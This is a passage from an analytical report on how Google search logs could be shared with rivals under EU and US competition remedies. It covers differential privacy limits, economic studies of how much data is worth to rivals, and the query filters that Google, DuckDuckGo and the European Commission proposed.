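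None of this removes the limit in the table, because the limit is part of the task's definition. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) defines the output as a subset of the items that users hold.

### Daily releases

Privacy losses add up. If a company makes two releases, each with an epsilon of 1, someone who reads both can shift their odds by up to a factor of e^2. Google has to send recipients new data every day (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026, *Anonymous in Name Only*). At an epsilon of 1 per day, the total epsilon after a year is 365.

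To keep the year's total epsilon at 1, Google would have to give each day an epsilon of 1/365 and a delta of 10^-10/365. Even if each person contributes only one query a day, the threshold formula then gives a K of about 10,300, so more than ten thousand people would have to type the same words on the same day. Tighter accounting helps when the daily epsilon is small. With it, 365 releases at 0.1 each add up to about 17 instead of 36.5, which is still far above the values in Korolova and colleagues' experiments.

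A single release per year would use the privacy budget better. In their experiments, with a cap of 20 queries per user, a year's log yielded 184 times as many distinct queries as one day's log. But competitors want to know what people are searching for now, and some of the data would be up to a year old. Google could also promise protection for each day separately, so that nobody could tell what the runner searched for on 3 March. Someone who read a year of releases might still detect that she had searched for the same thing on most mornings.

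### How other privacy notions compare

*Publishing Search Logs* (Götz, Machanavajjhala and colleagues, 2009) compares four privacy notions. K-anonymity did badly because it counts accounts, so an attacker can open k − 1 of them to make up the rest of the group meant to hide the victim.

Differential privacy with delta at zero, by contrast, is too strict to be useful. Suppose a procedure with an epsilon of 1 has at least a 1% chance of publishing any pair of successive queries that 50 people typed. Changing those 50 people's searches produces a log in which nobody typed the pair, and each change can cut the probability by a factor of at most 2.7. The procedure must therefore publish a pair that nobody typed with a probability of at least 0.01 × e^-50, or about 2 × 10^-24. In the paper's example, there are 5.3 × 10^35 possible pairs, so the output would be less accurate than an empty file,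 with about a trillion pairs that nobody typed and at most ten million real ones.

The two remaining notions both allow a small delta. One is the formula given above. The other, probabilistic differential privacy, requires that, except with probability delta, the output be one for which the pure epsilon limit holds. Götz and colleagues recommend this stricter version and prove that it implies the looser one but not the reverse. Their counterexample is a procedure that publishes a random possible search history other than the first user's. It passes the looser test and fails the stricter one, but a reader learns only one history that the first user does not have, so the example gives a company little reason to worry about the looser version.

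Their own algorithm resembles that of Korolova and colleagues, with a second threshold before the noise. They tested it on a month of data from 500,000 users, and these are the numbers of distinct items it published:

| Items kept per user | Keywords (of about 1 million) | Queries (of about 3 million) | Clicks (of about 4.5 million) | Pairs of successive queries (of about 3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
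| 1 | 6,667 | 3,334 | 2,813 | 331 |
| 8 | 5,372 | 1,440 | 1,001 | 100 |
| 40 | 2,964 | 408 | 246 | 13 |

The last column is relevant to the Commission's mini-sessions, which keep up to three successive queries together. Releasing the log under a formal privacy guarantee would remove nearly all of these mini-sessions.

Such a small output is useful for some jobs but not others. A search engine can answer faster if it keeps the lists of pages for popular words in memory. It needs only about the 85 most frequent words for this, and the private counts worked as well as k-anonymous data. When the algorithm suggested better wordings of a query, its suggestions were about as accurate as those from k-anonymous data, but it could make them for too few queries. A common way of rewording queries can appear only in pairs of queries that are each rare, and the threshold had removed the rare pairs.

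### Publishing invented queries

The limit on rare strings applies only to procedures that repeat what people typed. A company could instead publish synthetic queries, which a language model writes to resemble the real ones. The company can train the model on the log, adding noise during training. Or it can have a public model propose texts, then choose among them using noisy counts of how many real queries each one is closest to.

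*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces synthetic text without training or repeated voting. It converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. It divides the space of vectors into cells, keeps the cells that contain many texts, and computes a noisy average for each. A model then turns each average into text. On four benchmarks, the results were about as useful as those of the best method that requires one trusted party to hold all the texts.

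Applying the threshold to meanings is attractive for search data. If thirty people ask about running while taking letrozole in thirty different ways, no single wording passes a threshold of 23, but the topic might. Some of the long tail consists of rewordings, which may be recoverable.

Differential privacy does not let a company release the rest of the log, and Bao and colleagues' work shows why a careful company might withhold even more. A differentially private model can still write something close to a rare real text, and the user who wrote that text might recognise herself. Bao and colleagues add a second guarantee that keeps the output away from texts that few others resemble in meaning. This protects such users better, but it loses the unusual queries that competitors most want. The benchmarks also assume that each person holds one text, whereas a search user has hundreds, and hiding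 all of them takes more noise.

Most tests of synthetic text measure how closely it resembles the original. *DP-RFT* (2026), for example, trains a model with rewards for producing text like the private documents. With no privacy limit, its synthetic text was about 20% more similar to the originals than a competing method's on three of four datasets, and the paper reports that the advantage grew under tighter privacy budgets. But a recipient of search logs needs to learn something it did not know, such as the name of a new product or which page answers an odd question. It doesn't need queries that sound like Google's, because any language model can produce plausible queries.

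*ContinuousBench* (2026) tests this directly by checking whether a model trained on private synthetic text can answer questions about facts in the original texts. It uses epsilons of 10 and 100, which are very loose. It also tests a model trained with noise on the original texts, which did better in some settings but remained far below ordinary training. On news articles, accuracy rose with the number of times a fact was repeated in the data, so facts that few people mention are lost, as rare queries are.

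*SYNAPSE* (2026) may be the closest design to what the DMA requires. In it, several organisations share what they have learned about software tools for AI agents. A model trained with noise writes example requests for each tool, and a second private release of noisy counts determines how many examples each tool gets. The paper tests whether this helps tools that have usage records without pushing down those that have none. A search engine that ranked pages from synthetic queries would face the same question about pages that few people visit.

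Google has used the approach itself. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Release for Topics API Outputs* (2025) describes synthetic data that imitates the output of Chrome's Topics feature, which told advertisers about people's broad interests. Unlike free text, interests such as sport or travel come from a fixed list, and large numbers of people share each one.

### Should regulators insist on a formal guarantee?

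Korolova and colleagues insisted on differential privacy for much the same reason as Narayanan and Shmatikov, namely that improvised methods fail against attackers nobody foresaw. It is the only approach in this debate whose guarantee holds against any attacker.

Ted replies that a guarantee against every possible attacker would be "largely incompatible" with useful data in this case. About 15% of the queries that Google sees each day are new, Ted reports, and models that interpret queries depend on this variety. Almost none of the new queries could appear in a differentially private daily release, which supports Ted's claim. Ted was working for the Commission and had a design to defend, but had also helped to develop the algorithms that a formal release would use.

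Google's own two proposals did not offer differential privacy either. As Sánchez and colleagues describe them, both relied on k-anonymity, requiring at least 30 users for each query and 5 for each complete record. The second replaced failing queries with similar ones that passed. The Commission rejected both because it thought other methods would do less damage to the data.

Sánchez and colleagues side with Google on this. They argue that the Commission's thresholds are not based on a formal model or systematic tuning, and that the method must be safe by construction because nobody can inspect a daily stream of this size before it goes out. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave them the data and paid their expenses. Their preferred remedy is k-anonymity applied to the whole record, including the query. This is a formal rule that anyone can check, and it would leave no record unique, but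 its guarantee is weaker than differential privacy's. They maintain that an attacker would gain nothing by using fake accounts, since the only queries released as a result would be copies of the attacker's own. But the attacker with 29 accounts does learn that somebody else typed exactly those words. This weakness is narrow because the attacker has to guess the full query.

Others reject the idea that the data alone must carry the guarantee. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, write the risk as a product:

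risk = probability that someone attacks × probability that the attack succeeds

Contracts, audits and access controls reduce the chance that someone tries to re-identify people in the log, while changes to the data reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. Differential privacy in effect assumes that someone will try, and that the attacker knows everything about everybody else. That is very pessimistic when only a handful of audited companies hold the data, but much closer to the truth once a file has leaked. The legal scholar Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon has co-written papers on both sides of the argument. *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics* (Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) criticizes the Commission's April draft, and she is also one of d'Entremont's co-authors.

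*Google's top differential-privacy scientist* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Sergei Vassilvitskii, a Google scientist who specialises in differential privacy, told the Commission that its draft method was unsafe and offered alternative safeguards. His expertise is not in doubt, but Google loses little from a standard that would remove the data its competitors most want. That is a reason to check Google's arguments about privacy as carefully as Ted's arguments about usefulness.

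Regulators could also require a formal privacy guarantee for part of the data. Suppose 500 people reach a page through 400 different queries. No single query would pass the threshold, but a noisy count of visits to the page would, if each person contributed one click. A recipient could use such counts to decide which pages to crawl and which to trust, without seeing any query text. The counts would not help it understand a question it had never seen, because it would need the query text for that.

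## Economic studies: how much rivals gain from shared data

A formal privacy guarantee would remove most rare queries, and looser methods give less protection to the people who typed them. Whether to share these queries anyway depends on how much a competitor would gain from them. Economists have studied this using search logs, a field experiment and a small search engine that agreed to work with less data. The American antitrust case against Google also produced evidence on how the company uses its own logs. Google argues that the gains shrink quickly as data accumulates.

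### How much more Google sees

The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google receives nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. An expert witness compared 3.7 million distinct phrases that people searched on Google or Bing in one week. Of these, 93% were searched only on Google, 4.8% only on Bing, and about 2% on both. The comparison counts each phrase once, however often people searched for it, so it exaggerates how often Bing receives an unfamiliar query. According to a Google document in the court record, rare queries make up about a third of all searches and 90% of distinct ones.

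Google uses its logs at every stage of search. Queries help it decide which pages to crawl and how often to return to them. Clicks help it rank pages and work out what a query means, for instance that people who type "us open" want golf in June and tennis scores in September. The European Commission argues for sharing rare queries on similar grounds, saying that crawling, query understanding and ranking all need them.

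The ruling describes how much data two of Google's systems use. Navboost is essentially a giant table of queries and clicks from 13 months of searches. RankEmbed is a machine-learning model that matches queries to pages by meaning, even when the words differ. Google trains it on part of 70 days of logs, along with scores from human raters. RankEmbed uses a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models needed, yet it gives better results, especially for rare queries.

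This difference matters for privacy. A table gains little from a query that nobody will type again, but a model can still use it to learn how words relate to pages. If a hundredth of the data is enough to train a good model, recipients might learn much of what they need from a random sample of rare queries, which would expose far fewer people. But a hundredth of Google's logs is still a lot of data, and a sample would miss many of the pages worth crawling.

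Much of the testimony about the value of the data came from companies that hope to receive it. DuckDuckGo's witness said that access would speed up its index building by years. Google's argument is stronger evidence, because Google had an interest in playing down the data's value. It warned that rivals could use the data to train a model that mimics its rankings, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that extra data brings little benefit. Google's expert conceded that he had examined whether rivals could improve, not whether they could match Google.

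### A search engine that worked with less data

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. One night in April 2020, Cliqz ran the same queries 12 times with the same algorithm and the same index of pages, changing only the amount of click data, from everything it had down to 0.1%. This design separates the effect of data from that of better engineering, which comparing Google with its rivals can't do.

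The researchers sorted a week of queries into five groups by popularity and drew 1,000 from each. For 493 of these queries, two research assistants and several hundred online workers rated the top five results on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

| Group of queries | Average searches per query in the week | Share of all searches | Cliqz's quality as its data grew |
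|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Levelled off at about 20% of its data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Levelled off at about 20% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Levelled off at about 20% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still rising at 100% |
| Last 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still rising at 100% |

The raters found Cliqz's results about as good as Google's for the three groups of popular queries but clearly worse for the two groups of rare queries, even when Cliqz used all its data. A company with modest resources could therefore build a competent search engine, but Cliqz fell behind on queries for which it had few clicks.

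The Cliqz experiment is relevant to privacy because its method of removing data works much like a frequency threshold. To simulate having 10% of its data, Cliqz divided the number of clicks on each link by ten and rounded down, so any link clicked fewer than ten times for a given query got a count of zero. This did the most damage to rare queries.

Rounding down click counts may also exaggerate that damage. With 90% of the data, a link with a single click disappears, whereas a random 90% sample would keep it nine times out of ten. Klein and colleagues consider their results conservative, because an engine with less data would also have less to train its algorithm on and would get noisier counts. They are probably right about popular queries, but this is less certain for links with one or two clicks.

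The curve was still rising at the limit of Cliqz's data, and nobody knows how much closer to Google's level more data would have brought it. Klein and colleagues conclude that data sharing is necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient. Cliqz announced its closure shortly after the experiment.

"Rare" here also means rare among Cliqz's users in a single week, and many such queries are common on Google. Suppose Google has ten times Bing's traffic and people search for the same things on both. A query that Bing sees ten times a year would appear about 100 times on Google, and could pass the 30-user threshold of the dataset Google already offers. A query that Bing sees twice would appear about 20 times on Google and fail. A threshold therefore keeps some of the queries that a rival lacks, and these are safer to share than those it removes. Even so, almost no rival has taken up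 Google's existing dataset, and one witness in the American case said that data without the tail of rare queries was "not terribly useful".

### How quickly the gains shrink

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, measured the gains at Bing, a much larger search engine. They took 43,991 queries that Bing had not seen in the previous year and followed each for 12 months. They measured quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

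A query's click-through rate can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the search engine. When news breaks, the first people to search want to read the story, while later ones may just be checking a date. The researchers therefore used only the changes that came from Bing putting a different page at the top. For this to work, extra data must affect clicks only through the results Bing shows and their order, which seems reasonable but can't be checked directly. The curve they fitted is

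click-through rate = 0.1811 + 0.0056 × (n^0.0542 − 1) / 0.0542

where *n* is the number of earlier searches for the query. The curve implies these gains:

| Earlier searches for the query | Gain in click-through rate | Gain per extra search |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 | 1.4 points | 0.15 points |
| From 10 to 100 | 1.6 points | 0.017 points |
| From 100 to 1,000 | 1.8 points | 0.002 points |
| From 1,000 to 10,000 | 2.0 points | 0.0002 points |

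Both sides can find support in this table. Each extra search adds far less once a query is common, as Google says. But a rare query also has few future users to benefit from the improvement, and the two effects roughly cancel out. If sharing gave Bing ten times as much data on every query, each search would improve by one to two points, whether the query was rare or common. On this curve, rare queries matter in proportion to their share of a rival's searches. About 39% of Bing's searches are for queries that people type there fewer than 100 times a year, so these queries would account for perhaps a third of Bing's gain.

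Klein and colleagues' results suggest a larger role for rare queries, since Cliqz gained almost nothing from extra data on popular ones. The two findings may be compatible. Going from 20% to 100% of the data is a fivefold increase, and the Bing curve implies a gain of about one point from that, perhaps too little for the raters to notice.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work speculative because it rests on new queries, few of which ever become very popular. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a search counts as a failure if the user reads the answer on the results page and leaves satisfied.

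Work on Yahoo's logs suggests that anonymisation also reduces how much rivals can learn from shared data. Schäfer and Sapi's *Learning from Data and Network Effects* found that Yahoo's results improved as more users searched for a keyword. Allcott and colleagues estimate from it that going from 1 to 5,000 searches raised the click-through rate by three to five points, compared with 6.1 on the Bing curve. Schäfer and Sapi's later paper, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), reports that Yahoo learned faster from its users as a group when it had more data on each of them. Sapi works for the European Commission, whose own method deletes the codes that link a person's searches. If the finding holds, recipients would therefore learn less from each shared query than Google does. Both studies are observational, so they can't fully rule out that the queries with more data were simply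 easier to answer.

*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment in China at a smaller company that used the market leader's autocomplete service to produce its own search suggestions. The experiment randomly assigned more than 2.3 million users to suggestions with or without that service. Without it, the click-through rate on suggestions fell by 4.6%, according to Klein and colleagues' summary. The experiment did not cover search results. The leader also supplied finished suggestions rather than raw logs, so the drop reflects its algorithms as well as its data.

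### Would better results win users?

A clear improvement in quality helps competition only if people notice it and switch. Allcott and colleagues tested this with 2,354 American desktop users, whose searches they recorded through a browser extension. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% moved to Bing. When they offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those stayed with Bing after the payments stopped. Many had found it better than they expected.

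For some of the people paid to use Bing, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. They rated Bing's quality lower, but their use of it fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The true effect could be as large as nine points.

The researchers put these responses into a model of the American desktop market and simulated a rule that gave Bing all of Google's click and query data. Google's share stayed at 88.9%, and consumers gained about one cent each per year. By contrast, making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose cut Google's share by about 15 percentage points. Allcott and colleagues had put the result more cautiously in the 2025 version of the paper, writing that sharing "may have a limited effect on market shares".

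The estimate is small because the model predicts only a small gain in quality, users respond weakly to such gains, and most Google users would never find out that Bing had improved. The effect grew but remained minor when the researchers assumed the strongest response that their data allowed. Several of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, one had consulted for Google in litigation, and Bing supplied the logs, so their possible conflicts of interest don't all favor the same company.

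Mehta considered an earlier version of the study and ordered data sharing anyway. He pointed out that it covered only desktop searches, where Bing is already about as good as Google. On mobile devices, Bing has 1.3% of searches and is far worse than Google, so it might gain more. He also expected smaller search engines to gain more than Bing. The Cliqz results support him on that point, but Allcott and colleagues' model includes only two search engines and doesn't cover new entrants. Two weeks of worse results may also be too short a test. Witnesses from Bing and DuckDuckGo said users lose trust in a search engine that gives them bad answers.

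Mehta's decision to let Google keep paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers is a harder problem for the American remedy. He thought the payments made data sharing more necessary, because rivals would have to win on quality. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the remedies do little to change the conduct at the centre of the case. Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that better quality alone wins over few users who never try the alternative.

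Market share may be too narrow a measure, because sharing data could also change how much companies invest. Google's economist argued that both Google and its rivals would innovate less if rivals could rely on Google's data. The plaintiffs' economist expected stronger competition to push Google to innovate more. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Europe’s Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era* cites a 1956 precedent, when AT&T had to license its patents for free and innovation in the affected areas rose by 12% compared with similar patents. That is encouraging, but search logs mostly help companies do what Google already does, whereas patents describe inventions that others can build on in new industries.

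### Have language models made clicks less valuable?

In 2024 Mehta found that language models had reduced the need for user data but had not replaced it, and he held the same view in September 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, but his ruling still contains useful evidence on how AI companies use click data. That evidence differs between the model that writes the answer and the system that finds pages for it.

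The model that writes the answers seems to need little or no search data. Google considered using search data in the first stage of training its Gemini models and decided that the benefit didn't justify the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies didn't use it for this purpose either. Mehta refused to make Google share Gemini's training data because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Google's lead in search improved its AI answers. On tests of factual accuracy, Gemini had no clear advantage over its competitors. That counts against the Commission's view that search data gives Google's chatbots an advantage in finding information on the web, though a general accuracy test could miss an advantage on obscure questions.

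Clicks affect which pages Gemini reads. Google finds those pages with FastSearch, which relies on RankEmbed, a system trained partly on clicks. FastSearch retrieves fewer documents than ordinary Google Search and ranks them less well, but Google considers it good enough for this purpose. That suggests a chatbot can tolerate worse rankings than a person can, perhaps because it can quickly read ten pages and ignore the useless ones.

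A language model can't read a page that its search system never found. OpenAI's witness estimated that a bit more than half of what people want from ChatGPT relies on long-tail queries. Language models are least reliable on little-known facts, so they need outside sources most for the questions on which small search engines do worst. OpenAI had asked Google to supply search results, and Google had declined. Quality problems with other suppliers then led OpenAI to build its own index, which it described as a multi-year project.

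None of these studies measures how much click data improves a chatbot's answers. The Cliqz experiment dates from 2020, and Allcott and colleagues' logs end in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Someone could repeat the Cliqz design with a chatbot by asking the same questions, keeping the model and the index fixed, and varying only the click data behind its retrieval system. Click data would probably help more with crawling than with ranking. A capable model can assess whether a page answers a question, which replaces some of what a ranking system learns from clicks. But it can't assess pages that haven't been fetched, so even noisy counts of page visits would help a crawler choose among the trillions of pages on the web.

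## Measurements of how much data survives filtering

The economic studies suggest that rare queries matter to a rival roughly in proportion to their share of its searches. The number of rare queries the rival would receive depends on the filter Google applies before sharing. Google, its competitors and the European Commission have published figures for four filters: the one used for the dataset Google has offered since 2024, one that two researchers tested on DuckDuckGo's queries, the one the Commission ordered in July 2026, and one Alphabet proposed in May 2026 as an alternative.

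A filter can remove a much larger share of distinct queries than of searches. Suppose 60 people search for "weather ballina" and 40 others each type something that nobody else types. The log holds 100 searches and 41 distinct queries. A filter that removes queries typed by only one person removes 40% of the searches and 98% of the distinct queries. The term "unique queries" can be confusing because the Commission uses it for distinct queries, while Sánchez and colleagues use it for queries that occur only once.

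Four invented queries help to compare the methods. Thousands of people type "weather ballina". Few type "letrozole side effects running", but it identifies nobody. "Streetlight broken 14 quern lane ballina" contains the searcher's address. "Can a deaf postman drive a school bus ballina" consists entirely of common words, but Ballina may have only one deaf postman. Under each method's rules, the likely results are:

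| Query | Google's 2024 dataset | DuckDuckGo test | Commission's method | Alphabet's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weather ballina | Kept, as part of a quarterly total | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| letrozole side effects running | Removed | Kept | Kept | Replaced, perhaps by "letrozole side effects" |
| streetlight broken 14 quern lane ballina | Removed | Removed, if the software recognises the address | Removed, if the software recognises the address | Replaced, perhaps by "report broken streetlight" |
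| can a deaf postman drive a school bus ballina | Removed | Kept | Kept | Replaced, perhaps by "can a deaf person drive a bus" |

### Google's dataset of 2024

Buyers of Google's existing dataset get totals rather than individual searches. Each row lists a query, country, device type and result, with the result's average rank and its number of views and clicks. The file contains no durations, no addresses of ads and no location finer than a country. Google releases it once a quarter, and the data is on average 4.5 months old when it arrives, according to PPC Land's account of the Commission's decision, C(2026) 5091 final.

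Besides requiring 30 signed-in users to have typed exactly the same query, Google publishes the figures for a result only if at least five signed-in users in the same country saw it on the same type of device during the quarter. If fewer did, Google combines the device types, then the countries, and leaves the figures out if the total is still below five.

In December 2023 Alphabet told the Commission how much data the two thresholds remove. The Commission redacted the exact figures as business secrets, so the published decision gives only ranges: 90 to 100% of distinct queries and 30 to 40% of searches. Francis and Dewes estimate more than 99% of distinct queries and 42% of searches. Alphabet's range for searches is the better evidence, because Alphabet had access to the logs and had no reason to exaggerate the loss.

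Google's prices give some idea of how much data survives filtering. It charges between €1.50 and €9 per thousand distinct queries, depending on the buyer's search revenue, so the file for a full quarter costs between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. Both ends of that range imply about 1.1 billion distinct queries. The file has around 30 billion rows, so each query has on average 27 combinations of result, country and device.

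Only one company signed up for the dataset, which the Commission treats as evidence that the data is of little use. The filter probably explains much of this, but buyers also faced high prices, stale data and a three-year limit on access, and Google excluded AI chatbots. So we can't infer from the low take-up how many rivals would have bought the same queries if they had been cheap and a week old.

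### A word filter tested on DuckDuckGo's queries

Francis and Dewes argue that Google's rule wrongly treats rare queries as identifying. Their example is a question about whether Kellogg's or General Mills products contain genetically modified ingredients. Millions of people could have typed those exact words, even if nobody else did.

Their alternative looks for the parts of a query that might identify someone. Jerome and colleagues set out the procedure, which starts after the removal of user codes:

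1. Remove queries that contain a known type of identifier, such as an email address, a phone number, a bank account number or a full street address.
2. Split the remaining queries at the spaces, count how often each word occurs over a long period, and remove any query with a word that occurs fewer than, say, ten times.
3. Group the searches by device type, language, country and day, and drop any group with fewer than 1,000 users. Then divide each group's map into squares, merging neighbouring squares until each contains at least 1,000 users.

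Counting words catches secrets that the list of known identifiers misses. Jerome and colleagues give the example of someone asking whether "ct3EZ944f" is among the hacked passwords of the retailer REI. The retailer's name is common enough to pass, but the string is not, so the whole query is removed.

Francis and Dewes reported that the filter removed fewer than 5% of distinct queries. Jerome and colleagues reported that it removed 7.25% of DuckDuckGo's English-language searches. They expect the loss to fall to about 2% of searches at Google's volume, because a word that is rare in a small log is often common in a large one.

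These figures are hard to reconcile. Filters for rare words should remove a larger share of distinct queries than of searches, as in the example with 41 distinct queries, but here the share of distinct queries removed is smaller. Perhaps the grouping by device and language removed many ordinary searches, or the two figures come from different samples.

The forecast for Google also seems to assume that the threshold stays at about ten while the log becomes far larger. If so, more data would survive partly because the filter protects people less. Ten occurrences of a word in a small log suggest general use, but among Google's billions of searches they might come from one family tracking a parcel. The filter also counts occurrences rather than people, so one person who looks up the same tracking number ten times would get it through.

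Francis and Dewes report that the filters caught every problematic query in a manual review of thousands. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because few queries contain personal information. If the reviewers read 3,000 queries and 1% contained personal information, they would have had about 30 test cases. A filter that misses one case in ten would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time.

Jerome, like Dewes, works for DuckDuckGo, which stands to gain from a method that removes little data. Francis is director emeritus at a Max Planck Institute. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, received donations from DuckDuckGo in 2024 and 2025. Jerome and Francis acknowledge that only Google has the data for a full test.

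### The Commission's method, step by step

The Commission's method resembles the one tested at DuckDuckGo but has stricter thresholds. The decision describes it in recitals 594 to 611. Google must apply it every day to each search and send out the records in random order, at least seven days after the searches took place. There are four steps:

1. Remove user codes, exact times and other attributes that could reveal who is searching.
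2. Remove queries that contain a rare word or personal detail, and queries that are unusually long.
3. Replace the user's location with a region, and check that at least 1,000 signed-in users share the same region, device type and language that day.
4. Put some successive queries by the same user back together as mini-sessions.

Removing attributes does the most to prevent another case like Thelma Arnold's, because it leaves what Ted calls a "haystack" of single queries. Google must also delete the size of each item on the screen, which could work as a fingerprint, and leave out results that draw on personal accounts, such as Maps directions from home. The remaining data is still much richer than the 2024 dataset. It includes individual searches, the position of every result, the order of clicks, and how long the user spent on each item.

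Google must also delete the addresses of ads, which makes the data less useful. In an example from the Commission, 70% of people who type "odm" click an ad about hockey, 10% click an ordinary hockey link and 20% click a link about original design manufacturers. A rival that couldn't see the ad clicks would conclude that most people want manufacturers. Under the final method, the rival can see that 70% clicked an ad, but not that the ad was about hockey. It would have to infer what people wanted from the other 30% of clicks and could still get it wrong.

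Google removes any query containing an item that isn't on a list of permitted items. It must compile this list each month from 13 months of searches by signed-in users in the European Economic Area. Software first finds names, addresses, phone numbers, bank account numbers and similar details, treats each as one item, and then splits the rest of the query into words. In the decision's example, "john doe 200 wetstraat brussel 04 12 34 56 78 communications department" yields a full name, an address, a phone number and two ordinary words. An item goes on the list if more than 50 users have typed it, and it stays there for five years. (Ted simplifies this to 50 users in the past year.)

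Treating an address as one item protects the resident of Quern Lane. Thousands of people type "14", "lane" and "ballina", but fewer than 51 are likely to have typed the whole address. If the software doesn't recognise the address, it counts the words separately, and the query may pass. The filter for rare words would stop neither this query nor the deaf postman's question.

D'Entremont and colleagues calculate how often the software must recognise such details. They assume that a 5% risk of re-identification is acceptable and that a leaked identifier makes it easy to find the person. With no other protection, the software would have to catch 95% of identifiers. Contracts and security measures make attacks less likely, which lowers the required rate to 88% by their calculation. A stricter version, which allows for errors in the data and for the need to check each match, requires 97.6%.

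The researchers did not know what share of identifiers the software that Google used would catch. For comparison, they cited tools that remove identifiers from medical notes, and most of those tools catch about 95% or more. Identifiers are probably harder to catch in search queries, because people leave out capitals and grammar, and many surnames are also ordinary words. The calculation covers only queries that contain an identifier, so a rate of 88% doesn't mean that 12% of all queries expose someone.

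**Spelling corrections.** Google often changes a query before running it, for instance by fixing a typo, and must share both versions. It tests each version separately and removes the user's wording if only the corrected one passes. A recipient may see the corrected query but not the rare misspelling, which it could have used to train its own spelling correction. Published accounts differ on what happens when only the original wording passes. PPC Land reports that Google must remove the record, whereas Sánchez and colleagues write that Google keeps it with the original wording.

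**Removing long queries.** Google must also remove queries longer than 95% of the distinct queries that people typed in the same language in 2025. Sánchez and colleagues put the limit for English at 58 characters, within the range of 50 to 75 that Ted gives. The rule is meant to catch text that people pasted by accident, and long queries generally have more room for identifying details. But length is a crude sign of risk, since the deaf postman's question passes at 45 characters and a harmless question about breakfast cereals can be too long.

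**Coarsening location and device.** Google replaces the user's location with an EU statistical region (NUTS 3), which typically has between 150,000 and 800,000 inhabitants. The woman in Ballina becomes a mobile user in the west of Ireland who searches in English. If fewer than 1,000 signed-in users (50 in the April draft) share that combination on a given day, Google gives only the country. If there are still too few, it removes the record. Ted writes that 95% of users are in groups of at least 25,000, and the European Commission gives 29,000.

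Within each group, Google sorts durations into five ranges, each holding a fifth of the values. The recipient would learn that a page visit of 3 minutes 34 seconds was among the longest fifth, but not its exact length. This keeps most of what a ranking system needs, which is whether people stayed or came straight back.

**Rebuilding mini-sessions.** Google rejoins two successive queries if the user clicked a suggestion such as "Did you mean", or typed a new query that contains the whole of the old one. Ted's searches for "grand prix" and "grand prix attack" would stay together, and a recipient could learn that "grand prix" sometimes refers to chess. If the woman in Ballina typed "letrozole side effects" and then "ballina 10k results", the two would remain separate. Linking a typed refinement to the earlier query reveals little extra, because the new query already contains the old one. Clicked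 suggestions can change the wording more freely, so the cap of three queries matters more for them.

### How much the Commission's method removes

The Commission's test for rare words and personal details removes between 10 and 20% of distinct queries, compared with 90 to 100% under Google's rule, according to PPC Land's report on the decision. The exact figure for the Commission's test is again redacted. Many of the queries that test removes are false alarms, such as typos.

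Doubling the threshold from 50 users to 100 would remove less than ten percentage points more of the data, and the total removed would stay in the same range. This suggests the Commission could have demanded stronger protection without losing much more data. Because the exact figures are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the extra loss would have been one point or nine.

The 10 to 20% doesn't include queries removed by the length limit, which by design removed 5% of the distinct queries of 2025. Some long queries also contain a rare word, so the two losses overlap, and together the two tests should remove between 10 and 25%. The rule about 1,000 users then removes some more, especially among speakers of less common languages.

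The loss from the length limit will probably grow, because people are typing longer queries. Alphabet gave Sánchez and colleagues six months of Irish searches that had already been through the Commission's filters. The average length of distinct English queries rose from 28.4 characters in March 2026 to 29.0 in August. The researchers could not see the queries that the limit had removed, so they fitted a curve to the rest and used it to estimate the missing part. The curve is lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the lengths follow a bell curve. The share of queries over 58 characters is then

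share = Φ((m − ln 58) / s), with s² = ln(1 + σ²/μ²) and m = ln μ − s²/2

where μ is the average length, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point. (The paper prints σ² instead of s² in the formula for m, but its results follow only with s².) For March to August 2026, the estimated average is 33.66 characters and the standard deviation 16.71. That makes s 0.469 and m 3.406, and the share comes to 8.2%.

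Sánchez and colleagues use the same method to forecast a loss of 10 to 12% of distinct queries in 2027 and 13 to 15% in 2028. These forecasts extend a six-month trend by two years, and the average query length rose by only about half a character in those six months. A growing loss is plausible, though, because people type longer questions into AI Mode. The Commission's April draft would have recalculated the limit every week, which would have avoided the growing loss but released longer and longer queries. The Commission plans to review its measures every two years and could raise the limit then if the losses are large.

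Sánchez and colleagues' Irish data also gives the clearest picture of what survives. It contains 4.87 billion searches. (Their text has "million" in one place, but their detailed counts are in billions.)

| Period | Searches after filtering | Share whose query occurs only once in the period | Share whose query, region, device, language and day together occur only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 25.7 million | 35.1% | 43.8% |
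| One month | 897 million | 22.6% | 43.9% |
| Six months | 4.87 billion | 17.9% | 43.8% |

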